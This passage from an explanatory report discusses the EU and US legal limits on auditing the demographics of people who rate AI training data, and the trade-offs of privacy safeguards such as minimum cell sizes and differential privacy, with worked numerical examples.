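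ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a separate proposal to add a GDPR exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. Article 4a, by contrast, covers the deliberate use of such data to detect bias. An auditor who asks raters about their religion is using the data deliberately, so the proposed exception would probably not help.

### Limits on monitoring platform workers

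The Platform Work Directive regulates companies that use automated systems to organize paid work, whether online or in person. It should therefore cover a platform like Outlier for work done in the EU, even though its owner, Scale, is American. It would probably not cover a conventional vendor whose human managers assign and supervise all the work.

Article 7 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, reproduced by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2024), prohibits platforms from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. It also bars them from processing private conversations, collecting data while people are not working or offering to work, and inferring traits such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions.

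Under these limits, a platform couldn't run software that infers raters' politics from their labels or scores their stress from how they type. To test Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis, it could still log how many disturbing items a rater saw and when the rater took breaks. It is less clear whether the platform could use those logs to estimate strain, because the estimate would itself describe a psychological state. An experiment with volunteers outside the platform would avoid this problem.

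The directive also prohibits platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's biometric data, but its recitals allow them to compare a worker's face with an image the worker supplied earlier. So it doesn't ban every face check, and noyb's complaints rest on the GDPR instead.

EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law (Parekh and Bell, *EU Platform Work Directive*). Many were behind schedule. In August, Szabová called progress slow and expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on January 1, 2027 (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps yet. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country adopts its own law, so a rater's protection may depend for some time on where the rater lives.

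The directive's other main reform is a presumption that platform workers are employees when the facts suggest the platform controls them, though the platform can try to prove otherwise. The limits on monitoring apply to both freelancers and employees, so raters don't need to be classed as employees to be protected.

### Choosing raters by race or sex in the United States

An audit may conclude that a pool needs more raters from a particular group, but a developer in the United States usually can't respond by hiring people because of their race. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 employees from basing hiring, dismissal or pay on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Another federal law protects workers aged 40 and over. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but none for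 race.

These laws mainly protect employees, but vendors classify many raters as independent contractors. Courts consider how much control the company has over the work, not just what the contract says. A vendor that sets time limits, watches screens and decides when tasks are available may have trouble showing that its raters run their own businesses.

Section 1981, an 1866 law, prohibits race discrimination in contracts, so it protects contractors too. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women probably violated it. A rating project could face the same challenge if it were open only to Black contractors or paid them more than others for the same task. Section 1981 doesn't cover sex or age, so if a vendor rejects a contractor for being 60, the contractor may have to rely on state law.

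Neither Title VII nor Section 1981 would normally protect a Kenyan citizen working in Kenya. Scale's memos about turning away contributors from whole countries therefore probably affected many people who had no claim under either law.

Developers can broaden a rater pool more safely by advertising in more places, or by hiring for a relevant skill, such as understanding a dialect, and letting anyone take the test. OpenAI did something similar when it asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify. Reweighting labels carries less risk under employment law than selecting raters, because it doesn't change anyone's pay or access to work.

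### What each safeguard costs the audit

Voluntary disclosure is the simplest protection, but the people who decline may differ from those who answer. Suppose 20 raters share a religion. Eight are devout and mark 90% of a set of jokes as offensive, while the other 12 mark 20%, so the group's average is 48%. If five of the devout raters and two of the others leave the religion question blank, the average among those who answered is 36%. The auditor would underestimate the group's average by 12 percentage points and would have no way of knowing.

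Coarse categories make people harder to single out. Merging five ethnic categories into two would reduce the 90 combinations to 36 and raise the average number of people per combination to 3.4. But merging can also hide a difference between groups. If two equally large groups mark an item offensive 70% and 30% of the time, the merged category's rate is 50%, which may be close to the rate among other raters.

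An organisation can store raters' names and backgrounds separately from their labels, with a code to join them for approved audits. This limits the damage if either file leaks, but it doesn't protect raters from someone with access to both. An auditor who wants to follow up an unexpected result also has to request permission again.

An independent holder, such as a university, could run the analysis and return only group results. To respect Article 4a's ban on sharing, the holder might collect backgrounds directly from raters and receive coded labels from the developer, so that the sensitive data stay with the holder. It is unclear how the article would apply to a body that neither provides nor deploys the AI system. The arrangement also costs money, and the holder may not know enough about the project to notice if two vendors used different instructions.

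A minimum cell size hides results for groups with fewer than a set number of raters. With a minimum of ten, Prabhakaran and colleagues could not have published their finding about white men in the chatbot safety dataset, because it came from nine raters. Published totals can still reveal a hidden result. If one table shows that 16 of 40 raters found an item offensive, and another shows that 15 of the 39 raters outside a certain group did, anyone can work out that the group's only member did too.

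Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise to published results. For any possible result, it requires that

P(result with a rater's real labels) ≤ e^ε × P(result if that rater's labels were different)

ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 1, changing everything one rater said can make a published result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε protects raters better but requires more noise. If group sizes are public and each rater counts equally, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/(nε) to the average of a group of n raters.

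Suppose eight followers of a religion mark 45% of the jokes offensive on average, and 392 other raters mark 30%. Suppose also that individual percentages within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. Without added noise, the small group's average has a standard error of 15/√8, or 5.3 points. The 15-point gap is therefore 2.8 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence of a difference.

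With ε = 1, the noise added to the small group's average has a standard deviation of √2/8, or 17.7 points. The total uncertainty rises to √(5.3² + 17.7²), or 18.5 points, which is larger than the gap. The noise alone has a 15% chance of erasing or reversing the gap. The large group's average barely changes.

| Raters in the group | Typical noise for one published result | Typical noise for each of 20 results |
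|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.7 points | Over 100 points |
| 30 | 4.7 points | 94 points |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 28 points |
| 392 | 0.4 points | 7 points |

The last column divides the same total ε equally among 20 results about the same raters, because each result reveals a little more about them. An auditor who searches through many groups would quickly use up that total, which is another reason to choose a few hypotheses in advance.

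The noise is necessary only for figures that leave a trusted team. An independent holder could calculate the 15-point gap exactly, advise the developer to recruit more widely or check the instructions, and publish only the noisy averages. The advice would still reveal something about the eight followers as a group, but the developer wouldn't learn which of them had objected to which joke.
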